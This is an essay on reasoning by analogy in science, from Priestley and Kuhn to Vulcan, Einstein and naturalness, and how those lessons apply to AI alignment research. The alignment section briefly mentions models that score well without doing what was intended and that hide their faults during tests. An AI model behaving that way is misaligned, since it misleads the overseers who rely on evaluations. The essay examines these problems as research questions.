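# When research fields copy earlier breakthroughs, and what this means for AI alignment

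## What does it mean for a field to copy an earlier breakthrough?

Scientists often approach a new problem by giving it the same form as one already solved. Eighteenth-century physicists applied Newton's treatment of gravity to electricity. Economists borrowed equations from ecology. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, have modelled much of their work on past successes in machine learning, physics and biology. The practice has helped to found whole sciences, but it has also led able people to spend decades on work that produced little.

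In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley compared electricity with gravity. There is no electric force on a charge inside a hollow charged sphere, and Newton had shown that gravity also vanishes inside a hollow shell of uniform density because it follows an inverse-square law. From any point inside, the farther patch of shell in one direction pulls more weakly than the nearer patch opposite, but it is larger by exactly enough to make up for this. Priestley suggested that electric charges obey an inverse-square law too, and they do. Nineteenth-century physicists had an analogy that seemed just as good for spectral lines, the sharp colours that a glowing gas emits. They treated atoms as tuning forks and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), searched for groups of lines with the frequency pattern of a harmonic oscillator. They pursued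 this analogy for many years before quantum theory explained the lines in an entirely different way.

Philosophers call the earlier success the *source* and the new problem the *target*. Priestley's source was gravity and his target was electricity. The spectroscopists took from acoustics both a formula and a *problem shape*, which is a view of what to study (the spacing of the lines), what would count as a solution (a harmonic series), which method to use and what would show that they were wrong. A copied shape may also fail without anyone noticing, which leads to a *stall*, a long period in which an approach produces no confirmed new predictions and no better results than simpler methods. Misleading analogies can last a long time because the people who hold them keep producing data that fits them.

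### Why copying is normal

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argues that scientists ordinarily work by copying, and that students learn science the same way. Physics students regularly report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems at the end. They knew the law but could not yet see how a new problem resembled one they had solved. Kuhn considers Newton's second law, f = ma, only the sketch of a law. It becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²) for a falling body, mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²) for a simple pendulum, and two equations that resemble neither for a pair of coupled oscillators. Students learn which version to write by working through solved problems, which Kuhn calls *exemplars*.

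Researchers do the same. Kuhn illustrates this with three solutions, each modelled on the one before. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb back to its starting height on a second slope of any angle. He came to see a pendulum with a point-like bob as the same situation. Christiaan Huygens then solved the real pendulum, a solid body whose parts would swing at different rates if they swung alone. He treated the body as a set of Galileo's point pendulums and imagined releasing the bonds between them in mid-swing. Each particle would then rise as far as its own speed carried it, and their common centre of gravity would rise to exactly the height from which it had fallen. It follows that the body keeps time with a simple pendulum of length Σmr²/Md in modern notation, where r is the distance of each particle of mass m from the pivot, M is the total mass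 and d is the distance of the centre of gravity from the pivot.

Daniel Bernoulli found the same situation in a leaking tank. When a little water escapes through a hole at depth h, the centre of gravity of all the water falls as much as if that little had dropped from the surface to the hole. If each escaping particle then flew straight upward at its exit speed v, it would rise by v²/2g. Setting this rise equal to the fall h gives the long-sought speed of outflow for a tank much wider than its hole, v² = 2gh.

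One law covers all three cases, and it was usually stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent." Kuhn argues that these words are nearly useless to anyone who has not done the problems, because the skill lies in identifying the descent and the ascent in something like a tank of water.

An exemplar can also change which questions a field accepts. As Kuhn (1962) tells it, seventeenth-century natural philosophers accepted only explanations in which particles push one another, and they mocked appeals to hidden powers. Newton's gravity looked like such a power. But nobody could do without his *Principia*, and nobody could explain gravity by collisions, so physicists gradually accepted attraction as basic. By the 1740s, students of electricity could speak of attraction at a distance without ridicule. They then recognised that a charged body can electrify another without touching it, an effect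 called induction that their predecessors had attributed to leaks in the apparatus. Induction was key to Benjamin Franklin's analysis of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge.

Before Franklin, the study of electricity was in what commentators call Kuhn's *pre-paradigm* stage. There were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters, and each school built on the effects that suited its own theory. Before Newton, writers on optics had similarly felt obliged to start every book from the foundations. Without a shared exemplar, all facts seem equally relevant, and people miss the revealing ones. For example, almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being drawn to it. One school had the partial and rather crude idea that electricity was a fluid, so several of its members tried to bottle it,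 which led to the Leyden jar. Franklin's theory explained the jar and won over most of the field, although it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Evidently, a copied idea can be wrong in important ways and still organise good research.

### When a likeness is good enough

Kuhn resisted the demand for a rule for deciding when two problems are alike, but Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, supplied a way to compare them. In the standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, a physicist models gas molecules as billiard balls. Both have mass, so mass belongs to the *positive analogy*, the properties that source and target share. Billiard balls have colours but molecules do not, so colour belongs to the *negative analogy*, the known differences. Whether the two have the same cross-section when they scatter may be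 an open question, and such questions make up the *neutral analogy*. Research focuses on these questions because each one provides a hypothesis to test.

Philosophers disagree about whether an analogy can be evidence for a hypothesis. Hesse held that an analogy between the actual features of two systems can help confirm a claim about the target. Paul Bartha disagrees because the researcher already knew the similarities, so pointing to them adds no evidence. He argues that they can only make a hypothesis plausible enough to be worth testing. Priestley's case fits Bartha's view well, since the comparison with gravity gave a reason to test the inverse-square law, but measurements were needed to establish it.

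Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. He argues that whether an analogy works depends on some fact about its target. Galileo saw points of light appear ahead of the advancing sunlit edge on the moon, then grow and merge with it, and compared them to mountain peaks on earth, which catch the sun before the plains do. The comparison worked because straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Galileo used this fact to calculate that the moon's mountains were up to four miles high, which compares well with modern figures. Depressions on the moon resembled seas just as closely, but no fact about lunar water supported that analogy, and the depressions turned out to contain no seas.

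This is easy to say in hindsight. Heat moves from hot to cold much as a fluid would, so physicists took it for a conserved substance until James Joule and others showed that it converts into work. Norton remarks that a warning against weak analogies would hardly have helped them, because the analogy was strong given the facts they had. Only further facts can help, and engineers gather them. For example, the Reynolds analogy treats the momentum and heat that a fluid loses to the walls of a pipe as products of one mechanism, which gives f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St the rate of heat transfer. The equation is useful because friction is easy to measure and heat transfer is hard. Engineers found by measurement that it holds, roughly speaking, for gases in turbulent flow but not for liquids or for smooth flow.

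Equations are especially easy to reuse. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, calls the reusable ones *templates*. Some, like f = ma, still belong to a subject, since whatever replaces f must be a force. Others have only mathematical content. Vito Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish became more common in the upper Adriatic when the First World War curtailed fishing, and arrived at

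dx/dt = (a − by)x and dy/dt = (−c + dx)y,

where x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. Left alone, prey multiply and predators die off, each in proportion to their numbers, and contact between them slows the growth of the prey and the decline of the predators. In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin published equations of the same form for employment and labour's share of national income. High employment raises wages, higher wages cut profits and investment, and employment falls. Goodwin saw the likeness to Volterra's fish but did not lean on it. He built the equations again from economic assumptions, with coefficients that depend on further economic variables, and what he gained from biology was chiefly a stock of techniques for solving them.

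Humphreys uses such cases to argue against Kuhn that a perceived likeness may suggest a transfer but doesn't justify it. The justification is that the assumptions used to derive the template hold in the new field, and researchers can often check them directly. In one model of growing networks, each new node links to an existing node with a probability proportional to the links that node already has. This produces a power law, in which a few nodes have enormous numbers of links. Sidney Redner tested the assumption about linking on more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review* and confirmed it for papers with up to a hundred citations. Many others have seen a power law and assumed this mechanism, although other mechanisms also produce power laws. Humphreys reports the obvious objection that somebody still has to recognise that an assumption holds, and that this may be Kuhn's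 perception of likeness again. He replies that an experiment can often show whether two quantities are, say, linearly related, without anyone judging a resemblance. His reply seems right for equations, but it helps less when a field borrows a whole style of research with no stated assumptions to check.

### What a field can copy

A field copies most directly when it borrows the form of a theory, as Priestley did with the inverse-square law. In the 1930s physicists likewise described the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, and in 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used that picture to explain how a uranium nucleus can split.

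A field can also copy a method without copying the theory it came with. *Magnets, Spins, and Neurons*, by Knuuttila and Loettgers, describes how John Hopfield's model of associative memory successfully applied mathematical methods from the study of magnets to neuroscience. But a method that works on one problem can fail on another. The reasoning that led astronomers to Neptune later led them to predict Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

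Researchers may also borrow a way of posing the problem. Newton's example made it respectable to look for forces innate to matter. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in such attractions between substances had no equation from Newton to apply, but they set up experiments that nobody had imagined before. Kuhn judged that the later work of Lavoisier and Dalton would be incomprehensible without the data and concepts these chemists produced.

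A field can also copy only the outward signs of a breakthrough. In *Cargo Cult Science*, a Caltech graduation address, Feynman (1974) described South Sea islanders who had seen wartime aircraft land with goods. They later built runways, lit fires along them and sat a man in a hut with wooden headphones, but no planes landed. Feynman thought that some research in education and psychology was like this. The term "cargo cult" is unkind to the islanders. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018) explains that it dates only from 1945 and that anthropologists applied it to a range of Melanesian social movements, some of them from before the war. *Interrogating the 'cargo cult science' metaphor* (Gelman and Higgs, 2025) grants that the metaphor is short and catchy but objects that it slides from criticism of a discipline's norms into criticism of the people who work under them.

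Feynman said that cargo cult science lacks the habit of reporting everything that might make a result invalid, and of asking a theory to get something right beyond the facts that suggested it. His best example is an experimenter named Young, who tried in 1937 to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started. The rats kept going to the door where the food had last been. Young repainted the doors, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats could still find that door. They were using the sound of the floor, and they stopped finding the door only when he set the corridor in sand. By Feynman's account, later experimenters went on running rats through mazes without the sand, copying the experiment but leaving out the precaution that made it work.

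### Four questions for every case

No philosopher proposed the following questions as a set. They are a working tool for comparing the cases in later chapters.

1. *Is the feature that made the source succeed present in the target?* This is Norton's demand for a fact, and Humphreys's for assumptions that hold. Sound and water waves need a medium, and physicists assumed that light needed one too.
2. *Can researchers detect failure independently?* Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron was slightly too low. Later values crept upward over years, Feynman said, because experimenters hunted for errors in results far above Millikan's and looked less hard at results close to his. They were checking their work against the thing that they should have been testing.
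3. *Does the copy beat a baseline?* A baseline is the simplest method that a new one must beat to show that it adds something. A model that reproduces a known curve has shown little if a cruder model reproduces it as well.
4. *What would make its users give it up?* Feynman described parapsychologists whose effects shrank as their controls improved, and one of them who then called the demand for a repeatable experiment irrelevant.

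A field can answer the last question well and still persist through difficulties for a long time. Newton's followers were right to carry on even though they could not explain gravity mechanically, and Kuhn observed that science would cease if every researcher treated every anomaly as a crisis. How long to persist depends partly on research taste, the judgement scientists use before they know the outcome. But if people cannot name any result that would change their minds, they are no longer testing the copy.

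### The alignment problem

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, including when people can no longer check the work. Developers train models to produce outputs that score well, but a model may do so without doing what anybody wanted. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, contrasts mainstream AI research, which has to show what a system can do, with alignment research, which has to show what a system will not do, even under attack, in unfamiliar conditions, or when it hides its faults during a test. A success rate of 99.9 per cent is excellent for most purposes, but alignment researchers are concerned with the remaining 0.1 per cent. Navaie draws on aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but notes that alignment has no accident statistics from which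 to compute such a rate, no well-defined list of failure modes, and systems that keep changing.

Many alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic. They disagree about what to study, what a solution would look like and what evidence would show that a method works, so they often start their arguments from the foundations, as writers on optics did before Newton. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations in substance and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, audit or attempted attack on its central claim. The numbers are rough, because Navaie coded the papers alone while arguing for stricter norms, but even the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28 per cent. Fields have recovered from worse confusion. Leverage Research,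 which studies how sciences begin, cites Alessandro Volta, who had no instrument sensitive enough for weak currents, tested pairs of metals on his tongue, and went on to build the forerunner of the modern battery. However, Leverage deliberately chose its cases from fields that later matured, so they cannot show how often a confused field matures.

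## Why did winning arguments in physics fail when they were used again?

Physics offers some of the clearest cases of careful researchers reusing a good argument and failing, because the numbers are still available and anyone can rework them. Astronomers found Neptune by studying the orbit of Uranus, then studied the orbit of Mercury in the same way and inferred a planet that does not exist. Albert Einstein found a new theory of gravity, then spent some thirty years looking without success for a more general theory by what he believed was the same method. Particle physicists estimated the mass of the charm quark before anyone had detected it. Similar reasoning led them to expect a group of new particles at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, but experiments there have not found them.

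### Neptune and the companion of Sirius

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and by the 1840s the planet had clearly strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated with Newton's law of gravity. The British astronomer George Airy suspected that the law failed at great distances, while others suspected an unseen planet. Urbain Le Verrier took up the problem in Paris in 1845. Jacques Laskar's history, *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), describes the work he did before he settled on a planet. He recalculated the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn and reworked the old observations, which shrank the discrepancy but left it well above the errors of observation. He then rejected a resisting ether, a large moon and a comet as explanations. He kept a change in the law of gravity as a last resort, because people had proposed such changes before and closer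 study had always ruled them out.

That left a body pulling steadily on Uranus. Le Verrier at first used an empirical rule about the spacing of the planets to assume that it was twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. He then worked out where it had to be. His letter reached Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory on 23 September 1846. Galle found Neptune that night, 52 arcminutes from the predicted place, which is less than two widths of the full moon. John Couch Adams had independently reached a similar result in England.

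Le Verrier predicted Neptune's orbit and mass much less accurately than its direction. He gave the planet a mean distance from the Sun of 36 times the Earth's, with published limits of 35 and 38, and twice its true mass. The true distance is 30 times the Earth's. In 1848 a critic argued that the planet Galle found was therefore not the one Le Verrier had calculated. Le Verrier replied that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus for only about thirty years. An error in direction would have spoiled the fit to the observations of Uranus, whereas a planet placed too far away could pull just as hard if it was also too heavy. He was right, because those observations fixed the direction of the pull and little else.

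The inference worked on stars too. In 1844 Friedrich Bessel found that Sirius and Procyon wobble as they move across the sky. *Companions of Stars* (2014) recounts that he considered other causes, including disturbances in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that each star had an unseen companion. On 31 January 1862 the telescope maker Alvan Graham Clark tested a new lens on Sirius and saw a faint point of light beside it. According to *The Sirius System and its Astrophysical Puzzles* (2017), the point lay in the direction where Bessel's companion should have been. The companion was a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a burnt-out star, with about half the mass of Sirius and a tiny fraction of its light.

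Procyon's companion took longer to find. According to *Hubble Space Telescope Astrometry of the Procyon System* (2015), Otto Struve reported it in 1874 but withdrew the claim, and nobody saw the real one until 1896. Bessel had inferred it fifty-two years before that. Astronomers of the period had good reason not to give up on an unseen body after decades without a sighting.

### Vulcan

Mercury sometimes crosses the face of the Sun, and astronomers can time these transits very precisely. In 1845 Le Verrier predicted one to within 16 seconds, and was so dissatisfied that he stopped the publication of his tables. In 1859 he compared his theory of Mercury's motion with twenty-one transits observed between 1697 and 1848, and found disagreements of up to several minutes. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun. Le Verrier calculated that the other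 planets should move it by 527 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). When he added another 38, nearly all the transits fitted to within a second.

A Venus one-tenth heavier would also have explained the 38 arcseconds, but it would have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis faster than observations allowed. So Le Verrier proposed unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. He preferred a ring of small bodies, and Sheehan and Misch (2016), in *A special centennial*, point out that he did not at first want a planet. A single body at 0.17 of the Earth's distance from the Sun would need about the mass of Mercury, and he asked how anything so bright could have escaped notice during total eclipses. A modern estimate by Whitmore (2026), in *The Mercury Puzzle*, makes the difficulty worse, since a planet would need about a quarter of the Earth's mass at 0.15 of the Earth's distance,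 and half at 0.10.

Then a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault wrote that he had seen a small round spot cross the Sun the previous March. Le Verrier arrived at his house unannounced on 31 December 1859, questioned him closely and came away convinced. Within a week he had calculated an orbit of just under twenty days, and the planet was soon named Vulcan. It was much too small to account for Mercury's motion. Another astronomer, watching the Sun from Brazil at the same time as Lescarbault, reported seeing nothing unusual.

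PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, an excerpt from Thomas Levenson's book, describes the search that followed. A colleague predicted transits for the spring of 1860, but observers in Victoria, Sydney and Madras watched the Sun and saw none. Reports of moving spots kept arriving anyway. At the eclipse of 1869 Benjamin Gould took 42 photographs, reasoning that enough matter to disturb Mercury should shine about as brightly as the Pole Star. He found nothing and declared the hypothesis dead. Yvon Villarceau replied from Paris that the photographs could still have missed a suitable arrangement of asteroids. In 1876 a trained astronomer in China reported a transit, but photographs from Greenwich showed that he had seen a sunspot. Le Verrier meanwhile picked out five old sightings that could belong to one planet and predicted a transit for early October. When it did not occur, he allowed for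 a more steeply tilted orbit, on which the next transit might be years away. He still believed in the planet when he died in 1877.

The most convincing sighting came a year later, during the eclipse of July 1878. James Watson, a leading discoverer of asteroids, had memorised the stars around the Sun's position beforehand, and during totality he saw two that he thought did not belong. Lewis Swift also reported an unknown star. After both men corrected their figures, their positions disagreed, which implied four planets or, more probably, none. Christian Peters, a rival of Watson's, argued that they had seen two ordinary stars in Cancer, and that Watson had misplaced them because he had marked his telescope's direction in pencil on cardboard circles. Watson spent thousands of dollars of his own money on an underground telescope for finding Vulcan by day, but he died before it was finished,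 and no one ever saw a star through it.

Lick Observatory in California built cameras to search for a planet inside Mercury's orbit and sent them to the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908. The 1908 plates recorded 300 stars down to the ninth magnitude, far too faint for the naked eye, and all of them were already known. The observatory's director had said beforehand that finding nothing would be worth nearly as much as finding a planet, and he now considered the question closed.

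Einstein supplied the explanation in 1915. In general relativity, a planet's perihelion advances on each orbit by an angle, in radians, of

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's mean distance from the Sun (half the long axis of its orbit) and e the eccentricity, which measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 km, so the top of the fraction divided by c² comes to 27.8 km. Mercury has a = 57.9 million km and e = 0.206, so a(1 − e²) is 55.5 million km. Dividing gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43.0 arcseconds. Simon Newcomb had already corrected Le Verrier's 38 to 43 in 1882.

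The formula also explains why the reasoning had worked on Uranus. The advance per century falls with distance roughly as a^(-5/2), and at Uranus it is about 0.002 arcseconds, far too small to notice. Newton's law was therefore accurate enough at Uranus, though not at Mercury, for an unexplained motion to mean unseen matter.

### What could Le Verrier have known in 1859?

Le Verrier knew, and said, that the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was real and that a single planet large enough to cause it should have been visible. He could not have known that Newton's law needed replacing, let alone how. Even the obvious repair, a slight change to the law's exponent, fails. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with the power 2.00000016 of the distance instead of exactly 2. If the power is 2 + δ, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by about πδ per orbit, and Hall's δ gives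 Mercury its 43 arcseconds per century. But the advance per orbit is the same for every body. The Moon goes round the Earth more than 1,300 times a century, so its orbit would turn by an extra 140 arcseconds or so in that time, and astronomers soon found that it does not. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger suggested that clouds of fine dust around the Sun caused the discrepancy, which satisfied Newcomb that Newton's law did not need changing.

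Proposing unseen matter was therefore reasonable in 1859, and the same kind of explanation has succeeded since. In the 1920s, some physicists were ready to give up conservation of energy because energy seemed to vanish in radioactive beta decay, but an undetected particle, the neutrino, was carrying it away. Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy* reports the view of Ofer Lahav and Michela Massimi that scientists can never be sure in advance whether an anomaly requires a new object or a new theory. Cosmologists face this choice today over dark matter and dark energy.

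The later search for Vulcan is harder to defend. Procyon's companion could be arbitrarily faint without contradicting Bessel, but Vulcan had to reflect sunlight, so any given mass implied a minimum brightness unless it was spread through many small bodies. Searches could therefore have ruled out a single planet long before 1908, and for most purposes Gould's did. Vulcan's supporters did worst on the last of the four questions for judging a copied approach, which is what would make them give it up. After each failure, they proposed a new orbit or smaller bodies. Adding 38 arcseconds to Mercury's motion also fitted the transits as well as any planet could, so only a repeatable sighting would have shown that Vulcan explained anything more, and they never had one.

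### Einstein's search for a unified theory

Einstein reached general relativity differently, starting from a conflict between theories, as Levenson writes in *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* (2016). Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, but in Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, no influence travels faster than light. Einstein also had Mercury in mind by 1907, when he told a friend that he hoped to explain its orbit.

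Einstein's best physical clue was that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, so a person in a closed lift cannot tell whether the lift is standing on a planet or accelerating through empty space. This convinced him that gravity and acceleration are closely connected. By 1912 he was describing the gravitational field with the metric tensor, the set of quantities that fixes distances and times around each point of a curved space-time. He also knew that the energy and momentum of matter must produce the field, but he still needed the equation relating them to the metric tensor.

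Renn (2004), in *The Relativity Revolution from the Perspective of Historical Epistemology*, describes two ways Einstein looked for the equation for gravity in general relativity. He could start from physics, building up from Newton's law for weak and unchanging fields. Any equation he found this way would agree with Newton, but he had to check whether it held for observers moving in any manner. Or he could start from mathematics, with the Riemann tensor, which describes curvature. Equations built from it keep the same form in every coordinate system, a property called general covariance, but he had to check that they reduced to Newton's law and conserved energy.

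Einstein's Zurich notebook of 1912 and 1913 contains both kinds of attempt. According to *The Challenge of Editing Einstein's Scientific Manuscripts*, it also contains the correct equation in approximate form, which he rejected as physically unacceptable. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a different equation that lacked general covariance. He and his friend Michele Besso calculated that it accounted for only 18 arcseconds a century of the advance of Mercury's perihelion. He still kept it for two more years, then went back to equations based on the Riemann tensor in November 1915.

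In old age, Einstein credited this discovery to mathematics. He wrote that he could have found the equations only by trusting a formal principle, and that this had made him "a fanatic believer in the method of 'logical simplicity'" (quoted by the historian Jeroen van Dongen in *The Epistemic Virtues of the Virtuous Theorist*, 2020). Van Dongen argues in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) that these recollections understated the role of physical reasoning. At the time of these recollections, Einstein was pursuing a unified field theory, which would derive gravity and electromagnetism from a single set of equations, and he cited his earlier success to persuade younger physicists that mathematical simplicity was the best guide.

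Historians disagree about how far Einstein misremembered the way he reached his gravitational equations. John Norton, the philosopher who doubts general rules for analogy, thinks that Einstein did learn from experience to trust mathematically natural equations. He had found such equations in 1912, distrusted them, and lost three years. Renn and Michel Janssen hold that physical reasoning brought him back, because changing his definition of the gravitational field within his 1913 theory led him to the equations he had discarded.

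They also disagree about why he discarded them. *Genesis of general relativity* (2012) attributes the decision to a fixation on his earlier ideas about unchanging gravitational fields. *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (2011) calls it an error of judgement. Renn finds no single prejudice that explains it. He thinks Einstein had too many well-founded requirements and could find out whether they were compatible only by working through one candidate after another.

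Norton's reading makes Einstein's later method more sensible than van Dongen's does, but it doesn't make the method sufficient. Even if Einstein found the final equation through mathematics, he had already used physics to decide what the field was, what produced it and which tests the equation had to pass. When he turned to unification, he had much less physics to guide him. In one approach he dropped the requirement that the metric tensor be symmetric. A symmetric metric has ten independent components, and an asymmetric one has six more, the number needed to describe an electromagnetic field. The match is appealing, but no experiment suggested it. Electromagnetism also has no equivalent of the equal fall of all bodies, the clue that had started his work on general relativity in 1907. Two particles with different ratios of charge to mass accelerate differently in the same electric field,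 so an accelerating lift can't imitate the field.

Einstein paid some attention to experiment. In the 1920s he considered whether "ghost" charges might explain the Earth's magnetism and whether they could fit into a unified theory. Unification was also a reasonable aim. James Clerk Maxwell had united electricity and magnetism, and in the 1960s physicists united electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force, though they had quantum theory and decades of measurements to work from.

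Einstein's own attempts at a unified field theory went on for at least three decades and yielded no confirmed prediction. None of his unified theories did better than general relativity and Maxwell's theory used side by side. He readily abandoned individual equations. But with so little contact with experiment, he could conclude from a failed equation only that he had not yet found the right one, and it is hard to think of a result that would have turned him against the method itself. *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) calls the approach of the Zurich notebook "uniquely successful", and the approach did succeed only once.

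### Naturalness

Particle physicists use an argument called *naturalness* to infer things that nobody has seen. If a measured quantity is small, but theory makes it the sum of huge contributions that cancel almost perfectly, physicists who demand naturalness reject the coincidence and look for something that makes the contributions small. *Naturally Speaking* (Giudice, 2008), written just before the LHC began work, gives the exact criterion. In units of Λ, the highest energy at which the theory holds, a quantity may be much smaller than 1 only if setting it to zero would give the theory an extra symmetry.

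The standard illustration is the electron. Picture it as a charged ball of radius r. In units where the speed of light and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) equal 1, its electric field holds an energy of about α/r, with α ≈ 1/137. This cannot exceed the electron's whole mass of 0.511 MeV (million electronvolts) unless something else cancels the excess. So r must be at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, as large as an atomic nucleus, which corresponds to an energy of 0.511 × 137 ≈ 70 MeV. Above that energy, new physics has to come in. It does, in the form of the positron, the electron's antiparticle. In the 1930s Victor Weisskopf showed that the brief appearance of electron–positron pairs in empty space removes the large term and leaves

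Δm ≈ (3α/2π) m ln(Λ/m),

where m is the electron's mass. The logarithm grows so slowly that even at 10¹⁹ GeV (billion electronvolts), where quantum effects of gravity should matter, the correction is only 18 per cent of m.

Nobody discovered the positron this way, because Paul Dirac's theory of the electron had already required it and experimenters had found it before Weisskopf did his calculation. The argument about pions, a family of light particles, was also reconstructed afterwards. Charged pions are slightly heavier than neutral ones, and the electromagnetic contribution to the difference between their squared masses is (3α/4π)Λ². The measured difference is (35.5 MeV)², so Λ should be no more than 850 MeV, and a particle called the rho meson appears at about 775 MeV. But as *Implications of the Higgs Boson and the LHC for the MSSM* (2013) acknowledges, physicists did not predict the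 rho's mass from this.

The charm quark is different because physicists calculated a limit on its mass before it was found. Two forms of the neutral kaon, another short-lived particle, differ in mass by only 7 parts in 10¹⁵. In a theory with three kinds of quark, the calculated difference grows as Λ² and exceeds the measured one once Λ passes about 2 GeV. Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani had already proposed a fourth quark, the charm quark, which would remove the excess if it was light enough. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee calculated that its mass should be at most about 1.5 GeV. Experimenters found it later that year, with a mass of about 1.2 GeV.

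### From the charm quark to the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists applied the same estimate to the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the origin of other particles' masses, and it led them to the LHC's energies. Interactions with other particles add κΛ² to the square of the Higgs mass, with κ around 0.03. When Giudice wrote, the evidence put the Higgs mass below 182 GeV, which gives a Λ of 182/√0.03, or roughly 1 TeV. If nothing new appeared until the energy at which gravity becomes important, the contributions would have to cancel to one part in 10³². Giudice compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a point a millimetre wide. The LHC was designed to explore energies above 1 TeV, so any new particles that made this cancellation unnecessary should have been within its reach.

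The favourite candidates came from supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has a partner with a different spin. The partners' contributions to the Higgs mass cancel those of the known particles, if the partners are not much heavier than 1 TeV. Physicists knew they were repeating an earlier success. *Supersymmetry breaking made easy, viable, and generic* (2007) introduces the problem through the electron, whose mass stopped being a problem once the theory included an antiparticle for every particle.

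Experimenters at the LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012. Its mass is 125 GeV, which lowers the naturalness limit to roughly 550 GeV (κ also depends on the Higgs mass). They have found no supersymmetric particles. In the simplified models that experimenters use for comparison, searches in data taken up to 2018 rule out a partner of the gluon lighter than about 2.2 TeV and a partner of the top quark lighter than about 1.2 TeV, though lighter ones could have escaped detection if the particles' masses were arranged in certain ways. The run from 2022 to 2026, at slightly higher energy, has not led to a discovery either.

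Predictions based on naturalness had also failed before the LHC. Giudice recalls that physicists who would tolerate no cancellation finer than one part in ten had expected supersymmetry at LEP2, the last phase of the LHC's predecessor. By 2008, supersymmetric models remained viable only with cancellations of a few parts in a hundred. An older and much larger failure concerns the energy of empty space, which contributes to the expansion of the universe. By the logic of naturalness, its small value requires new physics at about 0.003 electronvolts, but physicists understand that range well and see no sign of anything new there.

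| Small quantity | New physics expected below | What exists | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron mass | 70 MeV | Positron, 0.5 MeV | Explained afterwards |
| Pion mass difference | 850 MeV | Rho meson, 775 MeV | Explained afterwards |
| Kaon mass difference | 2 GeV | Charm quark, 1.2 GeV | Mass predicted in 1974 |
| Energy of empty space | 0.003 eV | Nothing known | Failed |
| Higgs mass | about 1 TeV | Nothing found so far | Failing |

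### Is naturalness finished?

Craig (2022), in *Naturalness*, gives the best defence of naturalness, treating it as a practical strategy for deciding where to look, since physicists can imagine endless theories but run only a few experiments. Weisskopf's reasoning holds for every particle of the electron's type, and he wrote in 1939 that particles of the Higgs's type might require new features at an energy close to their own mass, which later proved true of the pions. Craig also warns that a bad answer doesn't make the question a bad one. Dirac wondered why the proton is so light compared with the natural mass scale of gravity and wrongly concluded that gravity weakens as the universe ages. Giudice notes that on Dirac's theory the young Sun would have boiled the oceans. But Dirac's question was a good one, and the theory of the strong nuclear force later gave it a natural answer.

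A supporter can add that the failure so far is a matter of degree. By the simple formula above, new physics at 2.2 TeV would require a cancellation of one part in sixteen. Detailed supersymmetric models usually need finer cancellations, but even one part in a thousand is far less extreme than one part in 10³².

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, author of *Lost in Math* (2018), objects to the reasoning itself. To call a near-cancellation improbable, a physicist needs to know how probable other values were. We observe one universe with one set of constants, so we cannot estimate those probabilities, and a preference for numbers close to 1 is a matter of taste. The existing theory also works when the Higgs mass is small. Physicists measure the mass, put it in, and calculate everything else correctly. Craig grants that the existing theory has no problem by itself. The problem arises only for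 those who expect a deeper theory from which the Higgs mass could be calculated.

*QFT without infinities and hierarchy problem* (2021) challenges the successes, arguing that "natural" is too loose a word to justify limits as sharp as 850 MeV. The complaint is fair, since the limits vary as the square root of the cancellation tolerated. If one allows a cancellation of one part in ten, the 850 MeV limit rises to 2.7 GeV and the charm limit rises from 2 GeV to more than 6 GeV. The rho and the charm quark would still lie below the limits, but the agreement would look much less impressive.

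Craig's appeal to the record is a better defence than an appeal to probability, but he admits that the record consists of many explanations after the fact and only a handful of predictions. The charm estimate is by far the best of these predictions, and when physicists made it they already had a specific proposal in which the kaon difference was finite and depended on the mass of one missing quark. For the Higgs, nobody knows whether a deeper theory fixes its mass, so nobody can check whether the feature behind the charm success is present.

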